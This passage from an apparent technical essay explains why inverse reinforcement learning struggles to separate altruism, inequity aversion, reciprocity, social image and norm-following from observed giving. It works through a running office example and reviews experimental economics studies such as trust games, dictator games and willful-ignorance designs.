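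With two other people and penalties averaged over them, the replacement still works if the altruism weight on each person falls by c/2 instead of c, so three-person data alone have the same ambiguity. But suppose Mara and Nadia keep their two-person weights when each is in a group of three and has more money than both other members. Giving one of the others 1 unit is now worth 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35 to Mara and 0.2 to Nadia, and each unit of her own money is worth 0.9 to either of them. If the gift costs 0.3 units, which either woman values at 0.27, Mara makes it and Nadia does not. Their choices in groups of two and three therefore separate them, provided that altruism towards each person stays the same in a larger group while the inequality penalty is averaged. If these assumptions are wrong, the estimate will be wrong.

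### Generous now or investing in later

When a choice has later consequences, more motives can produce the same choices. Potential shaping assigns any number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where γ is the weight on the next period. Over a whole course of action, these additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so they do not affect which course is best.

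Suppose Mara cares only about money, γ is 0.9 per month, and Φ is 10 when Jon is content and 0 when he isn't. The shaped reward gives her 9 points in the month when Jon becomes content and takes away 1 point in every later month that he stays content. Discounted back to that first month, the deductions also total 9. Someone who looked only at the 9 points she gains would call Mara an altruist, although she behaves exactly like a person who doesn't care about Jon.

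The additions cancel in any environment as long as they depend on what actually happens to Jon. But a program may attach the 9 points to the act of giving, because giving always made Jon content in the record. If gifts later stop making him content, the assistant still counts 9 points for each one and never incurs the deductions that would cancel them.

Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all courses of action in the same order exactly when they differ by shaping, by a positive scale factor, or by moving reward between the possible results of an act without changing its expected value. The last of these changes can turn a reward for altruism into a reward for being seen to give. Suppose half of Mara's gifts become known to the team, and she can't foresee which. A reward of 4 points for every gift has the same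 expected value as a reward of 8 points for every gift that becomes known, so she gives equally often under either.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch consider an agent whose noisy choices depend on the reward now and the value of the states that follow. Even if an observer knows the agent's choice probabilities exactly, any set of state values is consistent with them, and each set implies a different reward function. If Jon is either content or not and Mara can share or keep, there are four rewards to find, one for each combination of mood and action. Mara's record contains only two independent probabilities, one for each of Jon's moods, so two numbers remain undetermined.

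They also prove that observing an agent with the same reward under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine that reward up to a constant. Suppose that with γ at 0.9, Mara's score for sharing is 2 points higher than her score for keeping. She may value the gift itself at 2 points. Or she may lose 2.5 points by sharing now and get back a favor worth 5 points next month, since −2.5 + 0.9 × 5 is also 2. Now suppose γ falls to 0.5 because her contract may end soon. If she values the gift, the difference stays at 2 points and she shares 88 percent of the time. If she is investing in a favor, the difference drops to 0 and she shares 50 percent of the time.

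Cao and colleagues warn that estimates become unstable when the two environments barely differ. Their theorem also assumes that the reward is the same in both. If it isn't, there may be no reward function that explains both records. For instance, if Mara shares in public but not in private, and a program finds no single reward over payoffs that fits both, this failure shows that the program's description of the state is missing something.

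Even when the theorem applies, it only guarantees that an observer can recover a reward function, not the motives that make it up. Mara and Nadia have the same reward function over two payoffs. An observer could determine that function by watching them in a hundred environments, but as long as it depends only on those two payoffs, the observer could not tell whose altruism weight is 0.3.

### Motives and mistakes

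All of this assumes that the program knows how people turn rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a program that must learn this as well. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behavior and includes all her biases. They show that any behavior is compatible with any reward function if the planner is free to vary.

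Mara may split things evenly with Jon because she wants to share and does so competently. Or she may want Jon to have nothing, but always pick the option that is worst for that goal. She may also want nothing in particular and share by rote. All three explanations predict every choice she makes, in this office or any other, so observing her in more environments need not help.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude silly ones. A full account of a person's biases is complicated, while "she does whatever she does" is about as short as a description of her behavior can be. Reversing both the reward and the planner also gives an account about as complex as the sensible one. The measure of simplicity depends on the programming language, so their argument covers "reasonable" languages, and nobody has settled which those are.

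They conclude that a program needs normative assumptions, which it can't derive from observation alone. People make such assumptions all the time. Mara's colleagues, for example, don't seriously consider that she is trying to impoverish Jon and failing. These assumptions settle the extreme cases, but in some ordinary cases reasonable people would disagree about whether an act was a choice or a slip.

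Suppose the payroll form has an even split filled in by default, and Mara often leaves it unchanged. Her true reward for sharing is 1 point lower than her reward for keeping, so under the softmax rule she would share 27 percent of the time without the default. The default adds 2 to the log-odds of sharing, which raises the rate to 73 percent. A program that doesn't account for the default will estimate that she prefers sharing by 1 point, and more data will reduce the uncertainty around that estimate without correcting it.

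Other mistakes about behavior do less damage. If Mara's σ is 2 and the program assumes 1, it underestimates all her rewards by half but still ranks her options correctly. Under the general condition in Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper, which covers both examples, a wrong model of behavior is harmless for a given purpose if it has the same effect as changing the reward in a way that doesn't matter for that purpose. Halving every reward meets this condition when only the ranking matters, but the effect of the payroll form does not.

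In their longer 2024 study, Skalse and Abate discuss an experiment by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of behavior can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that better models reduce them. They also cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that wrong assumptions about which options a person had can be catastrophic. For example, if the firm required Mara to give Jon at least half and the program's model left out that rule, the program would infer that she was generous when she was only obeying the rule.

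Some experimental evidence also suggests that errors can lean towards generosity. In *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024), participants chose between a payment to themselves and a payment to somebody else. The baseline group took their own payment in 98.4 percent of choices where it was the larger one, and in about 1 percent of choices where it was zero. The paper's theory of imprecise thinking can explain both a weaker response to the amounts and a bias towards altruistic choices. A softmax model has no term for such a bias, so a program using it would count the bias as concern for the other person.

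### Beliefs about the other person

Mara's choices may also depend on what she expects Jon to do. Suppose each decides whether to work on a joint project. If both work, each gets 8, and if both shirk, each gets 4. If only one works, that person gets 0 and the other gets 9. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so a selfish person shirks whatever she expects the other to do.

With an altruism weight of 0.3, Mara gains 1.4 points by working if Jon works, because she gives up 1 point and he gains 8. If Jon shirks, she loses 2.5 points by working. She works if she thinks Jon is more than 64 percent likely to work, and at 90 percent, working is about 1 point better for her than shirking. Working is also about 1 point better for someone with an altruism weight of 0.7 who thinks Jon is 30 percent likely to work. Their decisions alone therefore don't provide enough information for a program to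 distinguish moderate concern and an optimistic belief from strong concern and a pessimistic one.

Hashidate (2021), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, studies this problem in a model where people know their own altruism but not each other's. If the fear of working alone is greater than the temptation to shirk, the same payoffs and correct information about how altruistic people are can support either full cooperation or none. The project example meets this condition, since anyone with an altruism weight between 0.125 and 0.8 works if she is sure the other person will and shirks if she is sure the other person won't. Two equally altruistic teams could therefore settle into opposite habits, and a program that ignored people's beliefs about each other would describe one team as caring and the other as selfish.

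Beliefs can also hide a concern for fairness. Fehr and Charness describe a market in which two people compete to accept a share of some money. Each would reject anything below 40 percent if they were the only one receiving the offer. But if each expects the other to accept 3 percent, refusing won't prevent an unfair outcome, so both accept. They look selfish, but an experiment by Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr supports the idea that beliefs are a main reason people behave this way.

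Economists often avoid this problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. If Jon works half the time and Mara thinks he works 90 percent of the time, a program that uses the true figure will overestimate her altruism. Researchers can also infer beliefs from a known reward, as they have for professional tennis players, who can be assumed to want to win. But when the question is why someone is generous, nobody knows the reward in advance. A modeller can instead ask Mara what she expects of Jon, or use decisions like those in the dictator game, where Jon has nothing to decide.

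### Motives that the model leaves out

A program can attribute Mara's behavior only to the motives in its model. Suppose her altruism weight is 0.2, and an audience adds 0.4 to what each unit for Jon is worth to her. If the model includes altruism but not image, the estimated altruism weight will include the average effect of the audience, so it is 0.6 when all the splits are public and roughly 0.4 when half of them are.

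Something similar may have happened in published estimates. In the meta-analysis that Fehr and Charness report, average envy rises from 0.27 in dictator experiments to 0.73 in games where both people make decisions, while guilt falls from 0.39 to 0.21. They note that people in such games are more likely to see each other as opponents. If the model has no term for reciprocity, someone who rejects a low offer as punishment for an unkind act would also raise the estimate of envy. The experiments had different participants, so the comparison doesn't prove that the missing term explains the difference.

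A modeller can look for motives that a weight has absorbed by estimating that weight separately in different parts of the data. If Mara's altruism weight is 0.6 in public and 0.2 in private, the model has left something out. But if the team watched every recorded split she made, each part of the data would give 0.6, and the check would not reveal the omission.

Adding the missing motive to the model may not solve the problem. If there was an audience at every split, fitting a model with both motives shows only that altruism and image are together worth 0.6 per unit. The altruism weight could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, and the program should report that range, even though the simpler model's single figure looks more precise.

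## Varying payoffs and intentions to separate altruism, inequity aversion and reciprocity

Data can separate two motives only if they include a situation in which the motives lead to different choices. Finding one takes some arithmetic, because a change that looks relevant may shift both choices equally. The table shows how much of her 100 Mara gives under three of the reward functions that led her to an even split: ln(x) + ln(y) for altruism, guilt and envy of 0.6 for inequity aversion, and ln(x) + h·ln(y) for reciprocity, where h is 1 only if Jon chose to help her. Except where noted, Jon has helped her, has no money of his own and receives 1 unit for each unit she gives.

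| Situation | Altruism | Inequity aversion | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original bonus | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Each unit given becomes 3 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Jon already has 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jon already has 100 and each unit becomes 3 | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| Jon did not help | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Jon did not help and each unit becomes 3 | 50 | 25 | 0 |

When gifts are tripled, the altruistic Mara still gives 50, which leaves Jon with 150. Her choice doesn't change because ln(3g) equals ln(3) + ln(g), so tripling adds the same number of points to every gift. The inequity-averse Mara gives 25, which leaves them both with 75, because any larger gift would leave her with less than Jon.

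Varying Jon's wealth helps separate altruism from inequity aversion only if the firm also triples the gifts. Without tripling, Jon receives one unit for each unit given, and both the altruist and the inequity-averse person aim for equal payoffs. If Jon already has 100, both keep the bonus. The altruist gains nothing by giving because a unit matters equally to two people who have 100 each. If Jon has 40, both give him 30.

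If Jon did not help, only the reciprocal Mara changes her gift. If gifts are also tripled, the altruistic Mara gives 50, the inequity-averse Mara gives 25 and the reciprocal Mara gives 0.

Even then, one gift would not identify Mara's motive. An altruist who weights Jon's term a third as heavily as her own also gives 25 when the firm triples her gifts. But the altruist still gives 25 at the ordinary rate, where the inequity-averse Mara gives 50.

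Noise also makes some gifts much stronger evidence than others. Suppose Mara can give only 25 or 50, the firm triples either gift, and σ is 1. If she is an altruist, the two gifts score 8.63 and 8.92, so she gives 25 about 43 percent of the time. If she is inequity-averse, they score 75 and −10, so she practically never gives 50. A single gift of 50 rules out inequity aversion, but it takes four gifts of 25 in a row to reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favor.

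### Changing the price of giving

Andreoni and Miller ran this kind of test with 176 volunteers from economics courses. Each subject made eight decisions, or eleven in the last session, about how to divide 40 to 100 tokens with an anonymous partner. Each token was worth 1 to 4 points, often a different number to each person, and each point was worth 10 cents. At the end, the experimenters picked one decision at random and paid it out.

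In one of their budgets, which matches Mara's tripled gift, the subject had 40 tokens, each worth 1 point if kept and 3 if passed to the partner. Someone who wants equal payoffs passes 10 tokens, an altruist with Mara's reward function passes 20, and someone who wants the largest total passes all 40. Subjects passed 12.8 on average. When a token was worth 3 points to the subject and 1 to the partner, they passed 8.

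Few individuals behaved like the average, so a program that fitted one reward function to everybody would describe hardly anyone. Forty subjects kept everything in every decision, 25 always equalized the payoffs, and 11 always gave the tokens to whichever person got more out of them. Andreoni and Miller assigned the remaining 100 to the nearest of these patterns. Counting everyone, 47 percent of subjects were closest to selfish, 30 percent to equalizing and 22 percent to maximizing the total.

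Before fitting any reward functions, they checked whether a stable one could have produced each person's choices. If Mara chooses division A when she could have had B, she should not choose B on another occasion when A would have left tokens to spare. Only 18 subjects broke a rule of this kind, and only 3 of them by more than a small margin. Of simulated subjects who chose at random from the same eight budgets, 78 percent broke the rules. So within this setting, almost everyone behaved as if maximizing some function of the two payoffs.

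The choices of the 25 equalizers still fit more than one motive. A person whose reward is the smaller of the two payoffs, the extreme case of the altruism formula, equalizes at every price, and so does a person with enough guilt and envy. These two people would choose differently when equality requires destroying money, and the last session, with 34 subjects, included such a choice. A subject might hold 10 tokens while the partner held 130, and the subject chose a single value for all the tokens, from 0 to 10 cents each. At 10 cents, the subject gets $1 and the partner gets $13. At 6 cents, the subject gets $0.60 and the partner gets $7.80.

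Any altruist chooses 10 cents, because both people then get more. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, each dollar the subject gives up narrows the gap by 12 dollars, so anyone with envy above 1/12 should choose 0. In the experiment, eight of the 34 subjects chose less than 10 cents on at least one budget, mostly when they were behind, and only one ever chose 0. For most subjects, then, envy was too weak to justify even a cheap reduction in the gap. The sample is small, though, and the partner had done nothing to annoy them. The test also provides little evidence about guilt, since a person with guilt below 1 never destroys money to reduce a lead.

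### Total gain against equality

When the firm triples Mara's gifts, a gift of 50 doubles the total from 100 to 200. She may give it because she cares about Jon or because she dislikes wasting an opportunity, and an equal outcome may matter less to her than either of these reasons.

Charness and Rabin put total gain and equality in conflict. In one of their games, the chooser could have 400 for each person, or 375 for herself and 750 for the other. An inequity-averse person has no reason to take the second option, which costs her 25 and puts her 375 behind, but about half of the choosers took it. In a similar game, the chooser got 400 either way and decided whether the other person got 400 or 750. Roughly a third still gave the other person 400, which envy would explain but altruism would not.

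In *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, Engelmann and Strobel (2004) removed self-interest by giving the chooser a fixed payoff and letting them decide only what a richer and a poorer person received. In one version, where a more equal division left less money overall, about 40 percent of choosers took the largest total and slightly fewer took the most equal division. Engelmann and Strobel concluded from the whole set of games that concern for the total and for the worst-off person explained behavior better than inequity aversion did.

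*The motive cocktail in altruistic behaviors* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment that varied several of these quantities at once, with 157 people recruited for the laboratory and 1,258 online. In half of the trials, a participant with 50 tokens saw how one stranger had divided 100 tokens with another, for example 88 to 12, and received an offer to help the poorer one. One such offer was to spend 20 tokens to give that person 60 more. The division, the cost (from 10 to 50 tokens) and the return per token (1.5 or 3) varied across trials.

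If someone cares about the strangers' combined tokens, the original division doesn't affect how much they value the 60 tokens. If they care about the gap between the strangers, they value the 60 tokens less as the division approaches 50 to 50, where helping would create a gap. Laboratory participants took about a quarter of the opportunities to help. The model that best predicted their choices combined seven motives, including these two. Wu and colleagues say that many of the seven would be unidentifiable if the task didn't vary the cost or return.

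About 39 percent of the online participants seemed to respond to a single feature of the offers or to choose at random, and a simpler model described them better. They also did worse on attention checks. Inferring a motive for each of them would mostly have meant treating inattention as a motive, and the same could happen with other large datasets.

### Taking away the earlier kindness

None of these payoff changes separates altruism from reciprocity in Mara's case. While h is 1, her two reward functions are the same formula, so they give the same reward at every price and every level of Jon's wealth. To separate them, an experimenter has to change what Jon did while keeping the payoffs fixed.

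Cox (2004), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, used a trust game to separate these motives. Two players each start with $10. The first can send some of it to the second, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second can return as much as he likes. A second player who returns money may be repaying the first player's trust, or he may be generous towards somebody who now has less than he does.

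Cox ran another version of the trust game with new participants. Each pair started with the amounts that a pair in the original game had held after the first transfer, but this time no first player had chosen to send anything. Second players returned $4.94 on average in the original game, while those in the new version gave $2.06. By this comparison, about two fifths of the returned money would have come back without any kindness to repay, and the other $2.88 is due to reciprocity. In a third version, the second player could not return money, and first players sent $3.63, compared with $5.97 in the original game.

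The $2.06 includes inequity aversion as well as altruism, because the second player is usually richer than the first after the transfer. Cox's method also compares the averages of different groups of people, with about 30 pairs in each version, so it can't show how much of any one person's repayment was reciprocity. For Mara, the assistant would need to compare bonus decisions that followed voluntary help from Jon with otherwise identical decisions that followed no help or help that his manager had ordered.

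The $2.88 also does not correspond to a single motive. Someone who sends money in a trust game probably expects some of it back. The second player may return money to repay the sender's kindness, to even out the resulting payoffs, or to avoid disappointing the sender.

### What people return, and why

In an ordinary trust game, the second player (the trustee) usually repays the same amount whether they want to avoid disappointing the first player (the investor) or to avoid inequality. Van Baar, Chang and Sanfey (2019), in *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making*, separated these motives by giving the trustee private information. The investor could send up to 10 tokens and believed that the experimenter would always multiply them by 4. The multiplier was actually 2 in a quarter of rounds and 6 in another quarter, which only the trustee knew.

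If an investor sends all 10 tokens, he thinks the trustee has 40 and presumably expects 20 back. The repayment then depends on the trustee's motive.

| True multiplier | Trustee has | Inequity-averse | Guilt-averse | Opportunistic | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Guilt aversion here means wanting to avoid letting the investor down, which is different from guilt in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. A guilt-averse trustee returns what the investor expects, even if that is everything she has. The opportunist always follows one of the two rules but picks whichever is cheaper at the time. In the reward function that van Baar and colleagues fitted, this is a minimum:

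U = θ·(share kept) − (1 − θ)·min(guilt + φ, inequity − φ)

The number θ measures greed. When φ is 0, the trustee considers only the smaller of the two penalties, which makes her opportunistic. She is consistently guilt-averse if φ is sufficiently negative and consistently inequity-averse if it is sufficiently positive.

Of 57 participants, 24 were in the inequity-averse region, 21 in the opportunistic, 7 in the greedy and 5 in the guilt-averse. The model also predicted choices left out of the fitting, with an average r² of 0.86. The researchers could not have estimated the model without the rounds in which the multiplier was 2 or 6. The model gives every trustee the same belief, that the investor expects half. This assumption matched trustees' own reports on average, but it could still be wrong for individuals.

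These shares could be a product of the game. A follow-up study, *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population* (van Baar, Klaassen and colleagues, 2020), had 102 new participants play one block with multipliers of 2, 4 and 6 and another with 4, 6 and 8. The second set makes guilt aversion less costly, yet only about 2 percent of the opportunists became guilt-averse. Estimates from the two blocks correlated at 0.95 for θ and 0.66 for φ.

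Another group played a reversed version, in which the true multiplier was always 4 and the investor's belief varied. This drew attention to the investor's expectations, so it might have made more trustees guilt-averse. The mix of types differed from the previous group's (p = 0.038), apparently because there were more guilt-averse and fewer greedy players, but that specific difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In all three datasets, about 40 percent of players were inequity-averse, 40 percent opportunistic, 10 percent guilt-averse and 10 percent greedy. All participants came from one Dutch student population and nobody played again months later, so the stability of any one person's motive is less certain than the stability of the shares.

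The follow-up also compared both parameters with a standard questionnaire-like measure of how much people value others' payoffs. This measure correlated strongly with θ (−0.68) but was unrelated to φ once the researchers controlled for θ, so knowing how generous someone was did not help predict which rule they followed.

Mara may feel she owes Jon for his favor because he cared enough to help, or because he plainly expects something back. Gao, Jolly and colleagues (2024), in *The psychological, computational, and neural foundations of indebtedness*, call the first motive communal concern and the second obligation. Communal concern covers both gratitude and guilt about having burdened the helper. They first surveyed 1,619 people in China. About 92 percent traced their indebtedness to guilt about burdening someone, and 39 percent traced it to the obligation they felt when they suspected an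 ulterior motive.

They then had 108 people play a game in which the player faced 20 seconds of electric shocks and an anonymous helper could spend up to 20 yuan to shorten them. Afterwards the player could send the helper some of her own 25 yuan. Some helpers supposedly knew that she would be able to repay them, while others supposedly believed that she could not. (A computer had set all of the helpers' contributions in advance.)

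Suppose a helper spends 10 of his 20 yuan. In the model that Gao and colleagues fitted, a player moved purely by obligation repays 10 if the helper knew she could repay him and 0 if he didn't, since he then couldn't have expected anything. A player moved purely by communal concern returns more if he didn't know. She sees him as having spent half his money out of kindness and returns half of her 25 yuan, or 12.50. If he did know, she discounts his kindness, and with a discount of one half she returns 6.25.

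Players reported more obligation, and less gratitude and guilt, when the helper knew about repayment. But the amount they returned depended mostly on how much the helper had spent, and it rose only slightly faster with that spending when he could not have expected repayment. Averaged across players, the two motives largely offset each other, so a record of repayments that left out what helpers knew would make the players look much more uniform than they were. Information about refusals also helps, since players who could turn help down did so 37 percent of the time when the helper knew about repayment and 30 percent when he did not.

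The repayment model could not separate gratitude from guilt, since both make people return more. Decisions about accepting help should separate them, because gratitude makes people more likely to accept and guilt makes them more likely to refuse. But when the researchers simulated players with known parameters and tried to recover those parameters from these yes-or-no decisions, the average correlation between true and recovered values was only 0.43, compared with 0.94 for repayments. Separating two motives requires a situation in which they have opposite effects on behavior, but each choice in that situation may still provide too little information.

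Changing the payoffs may also change the motive. In *Efficiency Recalibrates Social‐Emotional Trade‐Offs Behind Partner Choice in Direct Reciprocity*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2025) had 50 people receive equal help from two helpers, only one of whom knew about repayment, and choose which of them to repay. Each yuan sent was worth either 1 or 3 to the recipient. Unsurprisingly, players chose the helper who had expected nothing 46 percentage points more often when his repayment was tripled than when the other helper's was. The researchers also used players' ratings and choices to estimate the weight of communal concern relative to obligation, and this weight rose as repaying the helper who had expected nothing became more efficient.

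The calculations for Mara's tripled gifts assume that her reward function stays fixed when the firm changes the rate. If tripling also makes her care more about Jon, both changes affect her gift, but a program that treats the weight as fixed will attribute the whole difference to the rate. Liao and colleagues studied choices between two helpers, so the effect may be smaller or absent when there is only one recipient.

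### Similar generosity from different motives

Researchers at the University of Zurich instead created a known motive and then tried to detect it. They divided 34 people into two groups. In one, each participant watched a partner receive painful shocks, which was meant to induce empathy. In the other, the partner gave up money to spare the participant from shocks, which was meant to induce reciprocity. Everyone then lay in a brain scanner and made the same series of choices between more money for themselves and more for the partner.

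Both experiences made people more generous than they were towards a neutral partner, by about the same amount. A classifier that used only this increase guessed the motive correctly 41 percent of the time, no better than chance. Measures of activity in the relevant brain regions did little better, at 55 percent. Estimates of how those regions influenced one another raised accuracy to 68 percent, and to 77 percent when the researchers kept only the three most informative connections. These percentages are rough because there were so few participants, and selecting the connections this way inflates the 77 percent figure.

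An IRL program for money decisions won't have brain scans. This experiment suggests that such a program could measure how much more generous someone had become without being able to identify the motive. But the researchers deliberately gave both groups the same choices, so the choices could not distinguish the motives. Data on what the partner had done would have given the program strong evidence about the motive.

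Even the behavior was somewhat informative once the researchers looked at who had changed. Empathy, but not reciprocity, increased giving among people who had been less generous to the neutral partner, and the reverse was true among the more generous people. These subgroups had only seven to nine members each, but the pattern suggests that a program could learn something from how a person's generosity responds to an event, even when the level of generosity afterwards is uninformative.

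### What a user's records contain

Mara's assistant has access to her bank transfers, calendar and messages. In most of the transfers, the recipient gets exactly what Mara gives up. A few may differ, such as donations to a charity drive that her firm matches. Matching changes the price of giving, but the recipient is a charity, so the assistant would have to assume that Mara feels about Jon as she does about strangers. Her colleagues differ in wealth, but this does little to separate her motives when transfers are one-for-one. She probably never gets the chance to pay to reduce somebody else's income.

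Her records contain far more variation in who has helped her, but none of it is random. If she gives Jon 50 and gives nothing to a colleague who never helped her, she may be reciprocating. She may also be fonder of Jon, and he may have helped her because they were already friends. Cox could rule this out because his players were strangers and the experiment determined who had received a favor. The assistant would have to find cases in which someone helped her or didn't for reasons unrelated to friendship, for instance because Jon was on leave that week.

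Everyday life occasionally produces a hidden multiplier. Say Mara and Jon each pay 200 towards a hotel bill of 400, and the hotel later refunds 100 to Mara's card without Jon knowing. If she dislikes inequality, she sends him 50. If she only wants to avoid disappointing him, she can keep the refund, since he expects nothing. If the hotel instead charges her an unexpected extra 100, the guilt-averse Mara pays it herself, while the inequity-averse Mara asks Jon for half. The opportunist keeps the refund and splits the charge. The assistant can use such an episode only if it knows what Jon believed, which a bank statement doesn't show.

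Cases like these are likely to be rare. If Mara makes 300 transfers in a year and the motives would lead to different choices in four of them, those four contain all the evidence about which motive she has.

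## Varying who is watching and which rule applies to separate image and norms from concern for others

The team is watching and the custom applies regardless of the payoffs or whether Jon has helped. Finding out whether Mara gives for her image or because of the custom therefore requires changing the audience or the rule while keeping the payoffs the same. The table shows how much of her 100 she then gives under each of the five reward functions that led to an even split in her office.

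| Situation | Altruism | Inequity aversion | Reciprocity | Social image | Norm compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team watches and the custom is to share | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Nobody watches and the custom is to share | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| The team watches and earners keep their money | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Nobody watches and earners keep their money | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

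Only the image-conscious Mara stops giving when her choice is private, and only the norm-following Mara stops giving under the new custom. The norm-following Mara's new colleagues rate keeping everything as fully appropriate, so keeping everything is worth 100 + 30 = 130 points to her, while an even split is worth at most 80.

The 50 for social image on the earners-keep team assumes that Mara's colleagues still draw the same conclusions from each gift. They probably don't, because keeping a bonus reveals little about a person's character when everybody does it. If the team's estimate of the fairness of someone who keeps everything rises from 0 to 0.3, keeping is worth 100 + 60 × 0.3 = 118 points to the image-conscious Mara and an even split is still worth 110, so she keeps the money too. Comparing the two customs in private is therefore safer, because image cannot affect the result there.

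It is hard to make a split private, though. Mara's assistant keeps a record, and if she thinks somebody may read it, she still has an audience. Some experimenters use double-blind procedures, in which even they cannot link a choice to a person. Andreoni and Bernheim cite evidence that dictators give less and split evenly less often under these procedures. They also cite an experiment in which a third of anonymous dictators kept everything, but none did when dictator and recipient could identify each other. Meeting the recipient might also make a dictator care more about him, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of concern for image.

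### Letting chance take the blame

Andreoni and Bernheim kept the audience the same and changed only how much it could infer. They paired 120 students, and one member of each pair, the dictator, divided $20. At the end, everyone in the room saw who had received what from whom. But in some games a random device chose the transfer instead of the dictator, and the audience could not tell which had chosen. In one version, the device gave the recipient either $1 or $19, with equal probability. Dictators chose only after learning that their choice would count.

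A dictator who cares only about the two payoffs has no reason to respond to how often the device intervenes, because the device has no effect when she makes the choice herself. When the device never intervened, 69 percent of dictators gave half and 3 percent gave exactly $1. When it intervened in three quarters of games, 34 percent gave half and 48 percent gave $1.

A selfish person would give nothing, and a fair-minded one would give more than $1. Giving $1 was attractive because the device might have chosen it. When the device was active in three quarters of games, it transferred $1 in 37.5 percent of all games, and dictators did so in about 12 percent. Someone in the room who saw a $1 transfer could therefore be only about 24 percent sure that the dictator had chosen it. When the device's low transfer was $0 instead, nobody gave $1, however often the device was active, and more dictators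 gave nothing as the device became more active.

The third of dictators who still gave half could have used the device to hide a smaller gift, so they were probably not giving only for the audience. But they might have been following a norm rather than caring about the recipient. The experiment also does not distinguish wanting others' good opinion from expecting to benefit from it later. For example, Mara's colleagues may one day decide on her promotion, in which case a public gift could be partly self-interested.

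### Choosing not to know

A private test cannot remove Mara's wish to think of herself as fair, because she still knows how much she gave. If the estimate in her reward function, x + 60·(estimate), is her own opinion of herself rather than the team's, she still gives 50 in private, just as she would if she were altruistic.

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested anonymous givers by letting them avoid learning how their choice affected the recipient. Dictators chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In the basic version, the recipient got $1 if the dictator took $6 and $5 if the dictator took $5, and 74 percent of dictators took $5. In the other version, a coin toss had decided whether the recipient's two payoffs were swapped, which would make $6 the better choice for both. Dictators could find out for free by clicking a button. About 44 percent didn't click,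 and when the payoffs hadn't been swapped, only 37 percent of dictators took $5.

Anyone who cares enough about the recipient to be generous in the basic version should click. For a dictator with an altruism weight of 0.5, the generous option is worth 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 when interests conflict, and the selfish one is worth 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 6.5. Without the information, both options give the recipient $3 on average, so she takes the $6. Clicking is free and gives her a 50% chance of gaining 1 point. An inequity-averse dictator who would be generous when informed should click for the same reason.

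Dana and colleagues concluded that many generous people feel compelled by the situation and don't value the outcome itself. If a dictator doesn't know that her choice hurts anyone, she can take the $6 and still think of herself as fair.

But clicking takes a little effort, and some dictators may not have bothered. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replaced the button with two folders, one with the recipient's payoffs and one without, so that staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. They also made the experiment double-blind. The share of dictators who chose generously fell from 78 to 22 percent, although there were only 27 dictators in total.

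Later experiments found a smaller effect. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 comparisons with 6,531 participants. When people could avoid the information, 40 percent did, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people received it automatically, less than half the original drop. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports avoidance rates from 16 to 73 percent across 14 studies, and null results in Norwegian samples and some donation experiments. In one experiment, avoidance fell sharply when participants had to make an active choice about the information, and fell further when they saw it by default.

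Self-image explains only part of this avoidance. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2021) ran a control condition in which the decision-maker's payoff went to a third person, so no option was selfish and participants had no self-image reason to avoid the information. Among online participants, 65 to 72 percent avoided it in the usual game and 52 to 55 percent in the control condition. By this comparison, image explains 19 to 24 percent of the avoidance online and 34 percent among students. In another version, where helping the other person cost nobody anything, giving participants an explicit choice between seeing and not seeing the information reduced avoidance from 45 to 20 percent. Exley and Kessler suggest that confusion, inattention and laziness may explain much of the rest.

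They replicated the finding that people act more selfishly when they can remain ignorant, but their results make ignorance weak evidence about anyone's motive. Suppose Jon sends Mara a message about his money troubles, and she divides the bonus without opening the message. She may have been protecting her opinion of herself, or she may have been busy. Her assistant would learn more if she regularly opened such messages but left them unopened when she had money to divide.

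### Leaving before anyone asks

People also give up money to avoid being in a position to give. In *What you don't know won't hurt me* (2006), Dana, Cain and Dawes let dictators pay to leave the game without the recipient ever learning about it.

Suppose Mara can take 90 and leave, and Jon will never hear about the bonus. A selfish Mara would not leave, because she could stay and keep 100. An altruistic Mara would not leave either, because she could stay, keep 90 and give Jon 10. The inequity-averse Mara would also stay, because she scores 50 by splitting the bonus and 90 − 0.6 × 90 = 36 by leaving. So nobody who cares only about the two payoffs should pay to leave.

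The image-conscious Mara might leave, because colleagues who know nothing about a bonus have no reason to change their opinion of her. If their estimate for somebody they know nothing about is 0.5, leaving is worth 90 + 60 × 0.5 = 120 points to her, more than the 110 from an even split. Andreoni and Bernheim likewise explain leaving as a way to act selfishly without others thinking worse of you. But the norm-following Mara would also leave if the team had no view on leaving and its rating was 0, since 90 is more than the 80 she gets by sharing. A costly exit is therefore evidence against pure concern for outcomes, but it does not show whether image or a norm motivates the giving.

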